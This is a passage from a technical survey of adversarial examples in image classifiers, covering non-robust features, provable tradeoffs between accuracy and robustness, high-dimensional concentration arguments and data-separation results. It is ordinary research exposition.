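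Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network call the image a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

A person would call nearly every label in the new training set wrong. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing useful from them. Yet it learned to classify real images:

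| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes, such as dog and bird. The bottom row has the lowest figures but is the strongest evidence. With random targets, the perturbation may add a faint trace of the target's visible shape, and Gabriel Goh found that a network can learn a little from such traces. With fixed targets, every training image that shows a dog is labeled "cat", so a network that relied on visible shapes would call real dogs cats. The accuracy of 43.7%, when guessing would give 10%, means the network learned mostly from the perturbations.

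Ilyas and colleagues also argued that perturbations designed for one network often fool another because different networks use the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network, which is consistent with this explanation.

The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which repeats the relabelling experiment, calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

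It also does not prove that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a data set that has non-robust features but still allows a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, although ordinary training finds a fragile one. The two goals conflict only if non-robust features provide evidence about the label that robust features don't.

### Do the features survive a change of training method?

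Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern can help with classification without being a real property of the images. For example, an attacker can create a feature that predicts "cat" by stamping the same meaningless mark on every training picture of a cat. They proposed that a truly useful feature should help under several learning methods.

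They followed the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to build two versions of each data set, one containing robust features and the other non-robust features. They then trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training with labels. The other three do not use labels: contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked modelling fills in hidden parts of an image, and diffusion removes noise. Finally, they fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned. The table shows its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, as a share of the accuracy reached with the original images:

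| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts useful for a single learning method. They also find that adversarial examples made for a network trained with one method rarely fool networks trained with another.

These results limit the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but do not refute it. Networks trained on the relabelled images did learn to classify untouched photographs, and the tradeoff concerns classification accuracy. The comparison also favours supervised learning, because the features came from supervised networks. Learning a pattern too faint to see does little to reduce a network's error in reconstructing pixels, even if the pattern predicts the label well.

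The reply challenges a companion experiment more strongly. Ilyas and colleagues altered images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on these images produced a robust classifier. Li and colleagues found that such a classifier had limited robustness under AutoAttack, and that networks trained on the same images without labels had hardly any. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore isn't enough to make a network reliably robust.

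### Costs that remain with unlimited data

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict between accuracy and robustness persists even with exact knowledge of the data distribution. Researchers have proved that conflicts with other causes can persist too.

One cause is class imbalance. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two round Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction. The class at μ makes up a share π of the data. For an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than ‖μ‖, the classifier with the best robust accuracy answers +1 when

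(1 − ε/‖μ‖) · (x · μ) > ½ · ln((1 − π)/π)

If the classes are equally common, the right-hand side is zero and the rule is the same for every ε, so the Bayes classifier is also the most robust and there is no tradeoff. If one class is rarer, the boundary has to move with ε. An attack in effect shifts both clouds toward each other by ε, which weakens the evidence from the input and gives the prior odds more weight.

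The cost can be modest. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the conflict with ‖μ‖ = 1, a rare class that makes up 20% of the data and a budget of 0.5. Their formulas give:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| Best under attack | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Always names the common class | 80% | 80% |

The proof covers every possible classifier because, among regions with the same Gaussian probability, those with a flat boundary gain the least probability when expanded by ε in every direction. A third class can also cause a conflict between accuracy and robustness. If it lies between the other two, the most robust classifier may never predict it.

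Another lasting cost arises when some features are small but very consistent. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, analyses two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The best weights for clean inputs are Σ⁻¹μ, and the best weights under an ℓ2 attack are

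(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the budget. Suppose one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, with the signs of both means reversed in the other class. The clean rule gives the small feature 15 times as much weight as the large one, because it varies so little. It has a clean accuracy of 99.98%, but an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.6 reduces its accuracy to 8%. The robust rule gives the large feature 1.8 times as much weight as the small one, for a clean accuracy of 98.5% and a robust accuracy of 93.0%.

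Adding τ to every variance makes the small feature look less reliable, which it is under attack. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar effect in a related model, where a larger attack budget moved the learned covariance closer to the identity matrix. If the data vary equally in every direction that separates the classes, both rules point in the same direction, so the conflict disappears.

Kumano studies these weights in linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models. The transformer trains on many tasks, each a rotated version of the same pair of Gaussian classes. For a new task, it reads some labelled clean examples and then labels a perturbed input without further training. Kumano proves that adversarial training brings the robust error close to the best possible if the network has enough layers. The remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T + 1/n, up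 to a constant, where T is the number of training tasks and n is the number of examples in the prompt. If the classes differ in directions with unequal variances, the loss of clean accuracy remains however large T and n become. In that case, ordinary training also fails to reach the best robust accuracy, even with unlimited data.

Kumano also trained standard nonlinear transformers with six layers to distinguish pairs of image classes, and tested them on classes they had not seen. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%. These experiments used finite data, so they cannot show how much of the loss in clean accuracy would remain with unlimited data.

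Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) argue more broadly in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* that maximising accuracy inevitably makes a two-class classifier more sensitive to manipulation. Their classifier takes a single number as input, and the distribution of that number in each class is known. They define sensitivity as the fastest rate at which accuracy changes when someone shifts a parameter of these distributions, such as a mean. They prove that moving the decision boundary slightly in one direction from its most accurate position reduces sensitivity.

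This result differs from the others because the attacker shifts a whole class instead of choosing a limited perturbation for each input. The tradeoff is also mild at first, since a very small move starting from the most accurate boundary barely lowers accuracy but reduces sensitivity at a steady rate. The theorem assumes that accuracy is most sensitive to one parameter alone. Two equally common classes with the same spread violate this assumption by symmetry, and Dobriban and colleagues found no tradeoff for such classes.

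Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, found a lasting conflict between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack when predicting numbers instead of labels. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The true weights give the best predictions on clean inputs, but an ℓ2 attack of size ε can change a prediction by ε times the length of the weight vector, so shrinking all the weights limits the attack's effect. With true weights of length 1, noise of variance 1 and ε = 0.5, halving every weight raises the average squared error on clean inputs from 1.00 to 1.25 and lowers it under attack from 2.05 to 1.76.

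This tradeoff does not carry over directly to classification, because halving every score changes no label. Even in regression, it may not matter at every level of performance. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) derives a threshold for the clean error above which a model can become more robust without its clean predictions getting worse.

### Costs that more data removes

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to too few training examples. The analysis uses linear regression without noise, with more weights than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and training picks the set with the smallest norm.

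In a version of their example, the true weights on two inputs are 1 and 0, and the original training data don't constrain either one. The smallest solution sets both to 0. Adding a correctly labelled example in which both inputs equal 1 forces the weights to sum to 1, and the smallest solution then sets both to 0.5. The first weight is now closer to the truth and the second is further away. If the second input varies much more than the first in real data, for example with a variance of 9 compared with 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. The error rises even though the added example is correct, because the example determines only the sum of the weights and not each weight.

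One more suitable example would determine both weights and remove the error. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the extra examples cannot raise the clean error once the training data cover every direction. They also found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled images.

People need not label the extra data. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a second model trains on them with perturbations. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the tradeoff in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that robust self-training also mostly removes the tradeoff in another artificial problem, where the true function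 is a staircase.

However, moderate adversarial training can improve clean predictions when data are scarce. Javanmard and colleagues show this happens when there are fewer examples than weights, because adversarial training shrinks the weights, which also limits overfitting. With ten examples per weight, this benefit is almost gone, and stronger adversarial training soon makes clean predictions worse. With still more data, adversarial training approaches the best possible tradeoff between clean and worst-case error, but the tradeoff remains.

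Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it with the full data sets. The narrowing gap on CIFAR-10 suggests the opposite trend. Neither experiment shows what would happen with unlimited data.

Adversarial training also sacrifices less accuracy when the perturbation budget is smaller. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), adversarially trained classifiers converge to a Bayes classifier as the budget approaches zero. This result does not establish how much accuracy is lost at a fixed budget such as 8/255.

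Researchers disagree about whether the highest clean accuracy on photographs depends on non-robust features. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that people already classify images accurately and ignore imperceptible perturbations, so a classifier without the tradeoff must exist. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use non-robust features that people ignore. If so, a network trained not to use those features will lose some clean accuracy, however many images it trains on.

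## Impossibility proofs from high-dimensional geometry and their assumptions about data

Some impossibility theorems hold for every classifier, regardless of which features it uses or whether it compresses its input. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of substantial probability. If these theorems applied to photographs, no training method could remove adversarial examples, and compression would not be the cause. Whether they apply depends on how the data are distributed in the space.

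### Why nearly every point is close to a boundary

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the points within 0.1 of the equator make up about 10% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 784 dimensions, with one direction called north, they make up about 99.5%. This is because a point's coordinate in any direction, including north, is typically only about 1/28, or 0.036.

Suppose valid 7s evenly fill the northern half of a high-dimensional unit sphere and valid 1s fill the southern half. A perfect classifier puts its boundary on the equator, and all but about 0.5% of the 7s lie within 0.1 of it. A perturbation of 0.1 is small compared with the distance between two random points on the sphere, which is about 1.41.

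A curved boundary does no better than a flat one. An isoperimetric inequality shows that, among all sets that cover half the sphere, a half-sphere gains the least area when extended by a fixed distance in every direction. If the region labelled "1" covers at least half the sphere, all but about 0.3% of points lie inside it or within 0.1 of it, whatever its shape.

### Classifiers that make a few mistakes

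The same reasoning works for the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, put two classes on concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average ℓ2 distance from a random point there to the nearest mistake is at most about

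Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √N

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 0.104. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below 2 in a million. The attacked point stays on its own sphere, so its true class does not change, and the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were close to this limit. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet an attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. That is far less than 1.25, the smallest distance between any two of 10,000 random points. It is still more than 0.15, half the gap between the spheres. No accurate classifier can guarantee a larger distance than that against an attacker who may leave the spheres. With unlimited training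 data, a network whose neurons square their inputs learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples on the spheres. The theorem allows this because it applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any concentrated space, using the error-region definition. Let α(b) be the largest share of the space that can lie more than b away from a set covering at least half of it. Their proof applies when the error rate is greater than α(b):

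1. Suppose the points within b of a mistake cover less than half the space. The remaining points, S, then cover at least half.
2. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of the space lies within b of S.
3. The mistakes take up more than α(b), so some mistake lies within b of S. But S contains only points more than b from every mistake, so the supposition is false.
4. The points within b of a mistake therefore cover at least half the space. Adding a further distance b₂ reaches all but a share α(b₂).

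One example is the ℓ0 norm on inputs with independent coordinates. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs with 784 independent pixels, changing 85 pixels is enough to reach a misclassified input from 99% of inputs. With 78,400 pixels, changing 850 is enough, or only about 1% of them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time. But the pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images form a concentrated space.

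Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumes that each class satisfies Talagrand's transport inequality. This condition limits how far probability has to move to turn the class distribution into a different one, and its constant σ acts as the noise level of the class. Gaussian classes satisfy it, as do classes spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. Dohmatob uses the corrupted-instance definition and requires the classifier to make some mistakes on the class. Robust accuracy then falls quickly once the ℓ2 budget exceeds

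σ · √(2 · ln(1/error rate))

and at twice that budget it is no higher than the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, the two budgets are 3.03σ and 6.07σ.

For a Gaussian class, σ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation, so correlated pixels weaken the result. If 784 independent pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.2, then σ is 0.2 and the first budget is 0.61. If the pixels rise and fall almost exactly together, σ is 5.6 and the budget is 17. The typical distance from the class average is about 5.6 in both cases, so the attack is small relative to that distance only when the pixels vary independently.

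Because MNIST images vary mostly along a few directions, Gilmer and colleagues could construct a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. The errors of a convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate lay at an average distance of 1.3. The error rate alone therefore cannot explain most of that network's fragility.

Dohmatob found that the accuracy of another MNIST network fell slowly and then abruptly as the ℓ∞ perturbation budget grew, and suggested that the theorem might apply to real data. Xiong and colleagues note that MNIST might not satisfy the transport inequality that the theorem assumes. The abrupt fall is also weak evidence, because it happens whenever most images become misclassified at similar perturbation sizes.

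Dohmatob also states that the critical budget is √N times smaller for ℓ∞ attacks than for ℓ2 attacks, but this is not true in general. Suppose the 784 pixels of images in one class are independent standard normal variables, and a classifier errs on that class only when one particular pixel exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. By Dohmatob's formula, changing every pixel by up to 0.22 should reduce robust accuracy to at most 1%. But the attacker can raise the one pixel that matters by only 0.22, so robust accuracy stays at about 98%.

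### Perfect classifiers

Two further theorems do not require the classifier to make any mistakes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images. It turns d independent standard normal numbers into an image, and moving those numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, in whichever norm one chooses. They use the changed-prediction definition. If the classifier gives no label to more than half the images, the share whose label changes under some perturbation of size η is at least

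1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

Setting η to 2L gives 83%. The list of d numbers has a typical length of √d. If L is 1 and the images also have a typical length of √d, a perturbation of size 2 is 20% of an image's length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000.

A perfect classifier changes its answer only when the true class changes, so these perturbations would also change the class a person sees. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also conclude that if small perturbations do not fool people, no smooth generator with a large d can describe natural images. The theorem does not apply to a generator that uses a separate map for each class, because its output can jump from one class to another.

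They also compared the bound with trained networks, using a generator with d = 100. On CIFAR-10, the bound implies that at least a quarter of images have an adversarial perturbation whose norm is no more than 10% of the image's norm. The measured perturbation size was about 0.02% for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the networks were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires.

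Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, work with images whose pixels range from 0 to 1, which makes each image a point in an N-dimensional cube. Their data assumption is a limit U on how densely a class can fill any part of the cube. U is 1 if the class covers the whole cube evenly and 10 if it covers a tenth of the cube evenly. They consider any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, a condition that at most one class can fail. A random member of the class is either mislabelled or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

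1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the exponential is 0.0432 and the fraction is 0.0069, so the probability is at least 99.3%. With U = 10 it is at least 93.1%. The formula does not contain N, but distances in the cube grow with N. Two random points are about 11 apart in 784 dimensions and 23 apart in 3,072, so a perturbation of length 1 becomes smaller relative to the distance between points.

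Shafahi and colleagues derive a similar bound for ℓ0. With U = 1, changing 65 of 784 pixels is enough to cause an error on 99% of inputs. For ℓ∞, their method gives the same formula as for ℓ2, which does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist at the usual budget of 8/255, even when U = 1. They report that some sets nearly reach this limit, so a better proof could not tighten the bound much.

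| Theorem | Data assumption | Classifiers covered | Definition of adversarial example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres | Any with some error | Error region | ℓ2 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Any with enough error | Error region | Any in which the space is concentrated |
| Dohmatob | Classes satisfy a transport inequality | Any with some error | Corrupted instance | ℓ2, or along the data surface |
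| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with normal inputs | Any, even perfect | Changed prediction | Any norm |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Class density in the cube at most U | Any, even perfect | Changed prediction | ℓ2, ℓ0 and others |

### When the density bound becomes empty

The bound of Shafahi and colleagues is useful only while U stays moderate. If a class fills a cube with sides of 0.9 instead of 1, its volume in 784 dimensions is 0.9^784, so U is about 10³⁶. The bound is then negative for any ε below about 5, which guarantees nothing.

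More generally, let U = e^(λN), and let γ be the mean squared change per pixel, so that ε² = γN. The bound becomes

1 − exp(−N(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(γN))

For large N, this is positive only if πγ is greater than about λ. If density grows exponentially with dimension, the theorem guarantees that an attack succeeds only when the attack can change every pixel substantially.

A vacuous bound does not show that the data are safe. If two classes share the smaller cube, one can stretch it to full size and apply the theorem again. A perturbation of 0.9 in the smaller cube then corresponds to a perturbation of 1 in the full cube. Robustness also depends on whether the classes occupy different regions.

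Higher dimension need not by itself make classifiers more fragile. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier becomes b times as long. The image's ℓ2 norm grows by the same factor, so the relative size of the perturbation stays the same. Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern, while ordinary networks became easier to fool. CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each, were much easier to attack than digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which spreads them more widely through the cube.

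### Localized classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. A class is localized if a set S contains at least 1 − δ of its probability and has a volume of at most

C · e^(−Nε)

for some constant C. Pal and colleagues call such classes "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. The two are close to opposites here, since the cube theorem needs each class to spread widely.

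One proof shows that if a classifier has a robust error of at most δ under an ℓ2 budget of ε, at least one class must be localized, meaning that its probability is concentrated in a tiny fraction of the volume. The proof assumes that the data lie in an N-dimensional ball of radius 1. An input is safe only if it lies more than ε inside the region the classifier assigns to its label. Removing a layer of thickness ε from that region leaves at most (1 − ε)^N of its volume, which is about 10⁻³⁶ for ε = 0.1 and N = 784.

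Localization is a milder condition than the tiny volume suggests, since a class that fills a ball of radius 0.9 meets it. The condition can also be too weak to be informative. If 95% of images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is 95% robust, but the constant C is then so large that the theorem barely restricts where the images lie.

Localization also does not guarantee robustness, because all the classes may occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong localization, which adds the separation condition that at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the sets that contain the other classes. Under this condition, there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, except where these expanded sets overlap.

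Their example on the unit sphere puts one class within a distance of 0.1 of a chosen point, packed ever more densely towards it, and spreads the other class evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the first class's density has no upper limit, the sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee adversarial examples here. If the classifier uses a flat boundary around the first class, an attacker who can move each point by up to 0.01 can push about 10% of the first class across it and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second, so robust accuracy is about 95%.

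Strong localization does not rule out every argument from concentration. The two concentric spheres have no volume and lie 0.3 apart, so they are strongly localized for any budget below 0.15, and the sphere midway between them is a robust boundary. Yet every classifier that mislabels 1% of the inner sphere makes mistakes close to most points on that sphere. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, but not that training will find it or that a nearly perfect classifier is nearly robust.

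### The same images at higher resolution

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested these assumptions on three image data sets: vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes of food (Food-30), and synthetic pictures that the classifier had to match to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). They made versions of each image at several sizes.

To measure localization, they drew the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies, and calculated

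λ = −ln(volume) / N

For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so a typical side of the box shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

The estimates probably exaggerate the trend. The largest images have 27,648 values, and each class had only about 30,000 examples, most of them altered copies of the same few hundred pictures. With so few examples, the narrowest sides of the box come out too short. For independent Gaussian data, this alone would raise λ by nearly 0.4 between the smallest and largest sizes, and altered copies could make the effect larger. Most of the localization is also common to the whole set of images, since the box around all the VegSeed images had a λ of 2.31 at the largest size. The boxes do not show whether the classes are far enough apart for strong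 localization.

Even so, the density bound is vacuous by a wide margin. For 64 × 64-pixel VegSeed images, the average λ is 1.82. The attacks on the most robust network had a γ of 0.000667, so πγ was only 0.002.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks, combining four designs with four training or defence methods at four image sizes on each data set. They recorded the mean squared error (MSE) at which attacks had succeeded on 90% of the correctly classified images. The table shows the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. Sizes are the side lengths of colour images in pixels, so an image has 12,288 values at size 64 and 480,000 at size 400. The total ℓ2 length of the change to an image is the square root of the product of the MSE and the number of values.

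| Data set | MSE, size 64 | MSE, size 400 | ℓ2 length, size 64 | ℓ2 length, size 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.93 | 1.22 |

On VegSeed, the distortion per pixel fell by a factor of 15, but the total length of the attack rose by a factor of 1.6. The images became about 6.25 times as long, so the attacks shrank relative to the images. The two VegSeed figures come from different networks. For adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, the total length rose by a factor of about 2.6 on both VegSeed and Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell for several designs, including from 0.93 to 0.32 for adversarially trained MobileNets. The attack needed to fool a network therefore did not always get shorter as the images got larger.

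The fall in distortion per pixel also cannot be a limit on every classifier. Suppose a classifier for images of size 256 averages each 4 × 4 block of pixels and passes the result to the network for size 64. Averaging never increases the MSE of a perturbation, so the combined classifier tolerates at least as much distortion per pixel as the smaller network. On VegSeed, the attack on the best network at size 64 had an MSE nine times that of the attack on the best network at size 256, so discarding fifteen sixteenths of the input numbers in this way would make the classifier more robust. The comparison is approximate because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues resized their images slightly differently. The combined classifier would probably also be less accurate on clean images, since clean accuracy was typically lower for small images.

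These results weaken the explanation based on how evenly classes fill the cube of possible images, because its main assumption fails and its bound predicts nothing. They do not refute theories in which the data lie on a thin surface and concentration occurs along it, as with the concentric spheres or a smooth generator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of neural networks. One alternative explanation, that a network's gradients grow with input size, does not depend on how the data fill the space.

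### The extra distortion for a targeted attack

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks. A target class may occupy much less than half the cube, so the attacker first needs some extra distance to make the set of points within reach of it cover half. If every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, the extra ℓ2 distance is about

√(ln(1/V₀) / π)

For 15 equally common labels, the extra distance is 0.93, whatever the size of the image. If the distortion per pixel is fixed, the total length of an attack grows as √N, where N is the number of pixels, so the extra distance becomes negligible for large images. The theorem still requires the data to have a bounded density, which the measured localization of the data contradicts.

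In the experiments, targeted attacks on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the MSE of untargeted ones at size 64 and 2.3 times at size 400, averaged over targets. For the hardest target, the ratio fell from 6.3 to 3.2. On Food-30 the average ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but on ResynthDB it was 3.5 at the smallest size and 3.9 at the largest.

Total perturbation lengths fit the theorem less well. The gap between the targeted and untargeted lengths narrowed from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed but widened from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30, where the theorem predicts a fixed extra distance of about 1. Still, in every experiment, an attacker could choose the wrong label with a perturbation at most about 2.5 times as long as an untargeted one, even for the hardest target.

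## When a classifier can be both accurate and robust

The proofs that no classifier can be both accurate and robust assume that the classes spread widely through the space of inputs. If the classes are instead separated by some distance, there is always a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* and argued that photographs meet the condition. Training may still fail to find such a classifier, because it can require more data, a larger network or more computing time than anyone has.

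### Classes that keep their distance

Suppose that inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, in whatever norm limits the attacker. This resembles strong localization, but it allows no exceptions. Yang and colleagues give each class a score,

score for class i = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and choose the class with the lowest score. This is the minimum-distance classifier, for someone who knows every valid member of each class. A valid 7 has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation shorter than r changes each score by less than 1, so the label stays the same. The scores are also smooth near the data, since they never change faster than 1/r per unit of distance.

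Yang and colleagues tested whether real images are far enough apart by measuring ℓ∞ distances in four data sets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They left out a few training images, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels.

| Data set | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
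| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for these images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification. They object that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, are not separated, because normal distributions extend without limit and overlap.

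But distances between samples can't show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because data from that same model would easily pass the test. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature. That is over 60 times the budget of 0.06, whereas the corresponding ratio for CIFAR-10 is about 7. Yet no classifier for this model can have both 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy. In high dimensions, samples lie far apart even when their classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible for the whole distribution, though they expect close pairs to be rare.

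Their training experiments are better evidence that existing networks fall short of what is possible. An adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of CIFAR-10 training images correctly and withstood a ten-step attack on 93.5% of them. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%, so much of this robustness did not carry over to new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to the training method TRADES raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the network trained without dropout had not reached any limit on combining them.

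### Too few examples of the robust rule

Poor results on new images may reflect a shortage of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) contains a theorem about this. For any size of training set, there is a family of tasks with three properties:

- every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy;
- a learning algorithm exists that always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy;
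- every learning algorithm, averaged over the tasks, ends up with less than 51% robust accuracy.

In these tasks, the sign of one feature always gives the label, but an attacker can flip that sign. The signs of other features also determine the label, and a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot flip them, but the rule connecting them to the label differs from task to task. If there are 50 such features and the rule can be anything, it must assign a label to each of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) sign patterns. A training set of 60,000 examples gives the labels for at most 60,000 of them. Photographs are surely more regular than this, so the theorem shows only that robustness can require far more data than clean accuracy does.

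### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019) suggests in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that the tradeoff may come from the kind of classifier people train. In one of his examples, each feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with 51% probability and its opposite otherwise. With 40,000 features, their sum averages 800 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 200, so the sum has the wrong sign only about three times in 100,000.

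An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000, which reverses the answer every time. A linear classifier that uses a single feature withstands this attack but is right only 51% of the time. For linear classifiers that add up some subset of the features, Nakkiran proves that

robust accuracy ≤ (clean error)^γ

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the budget. As the clean error approaches zero, so does robust accuracy.

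The conflict disappears if the classifier rounds each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up. Rounding undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so robust and clean accuracy are both 99.997%. This classifier becomes robust by discarding information, contrary to the feature compression hypothesis.

A neural network can round its inputs with one extra layer, so this example is no real obstacle for networks. Nakkiran gives a harder example, in which the input consists of n random bits and one extra number. The extra number reveals the label but is small enough for an attacker to erase. The label is also a function of the n bits, and for some functions, any program that predicts the label from those bits much better than guessing needs a running time that grows exponentially with n. A classifier can get perfect clean accuracy by reading the extra number, but a robust classifier has to compute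 the function. Nakkiran admits that such functions are unlikely to occur in nature. A function too hard for networks of a particular size would be more realistic.

### How many parameters smoothness takes

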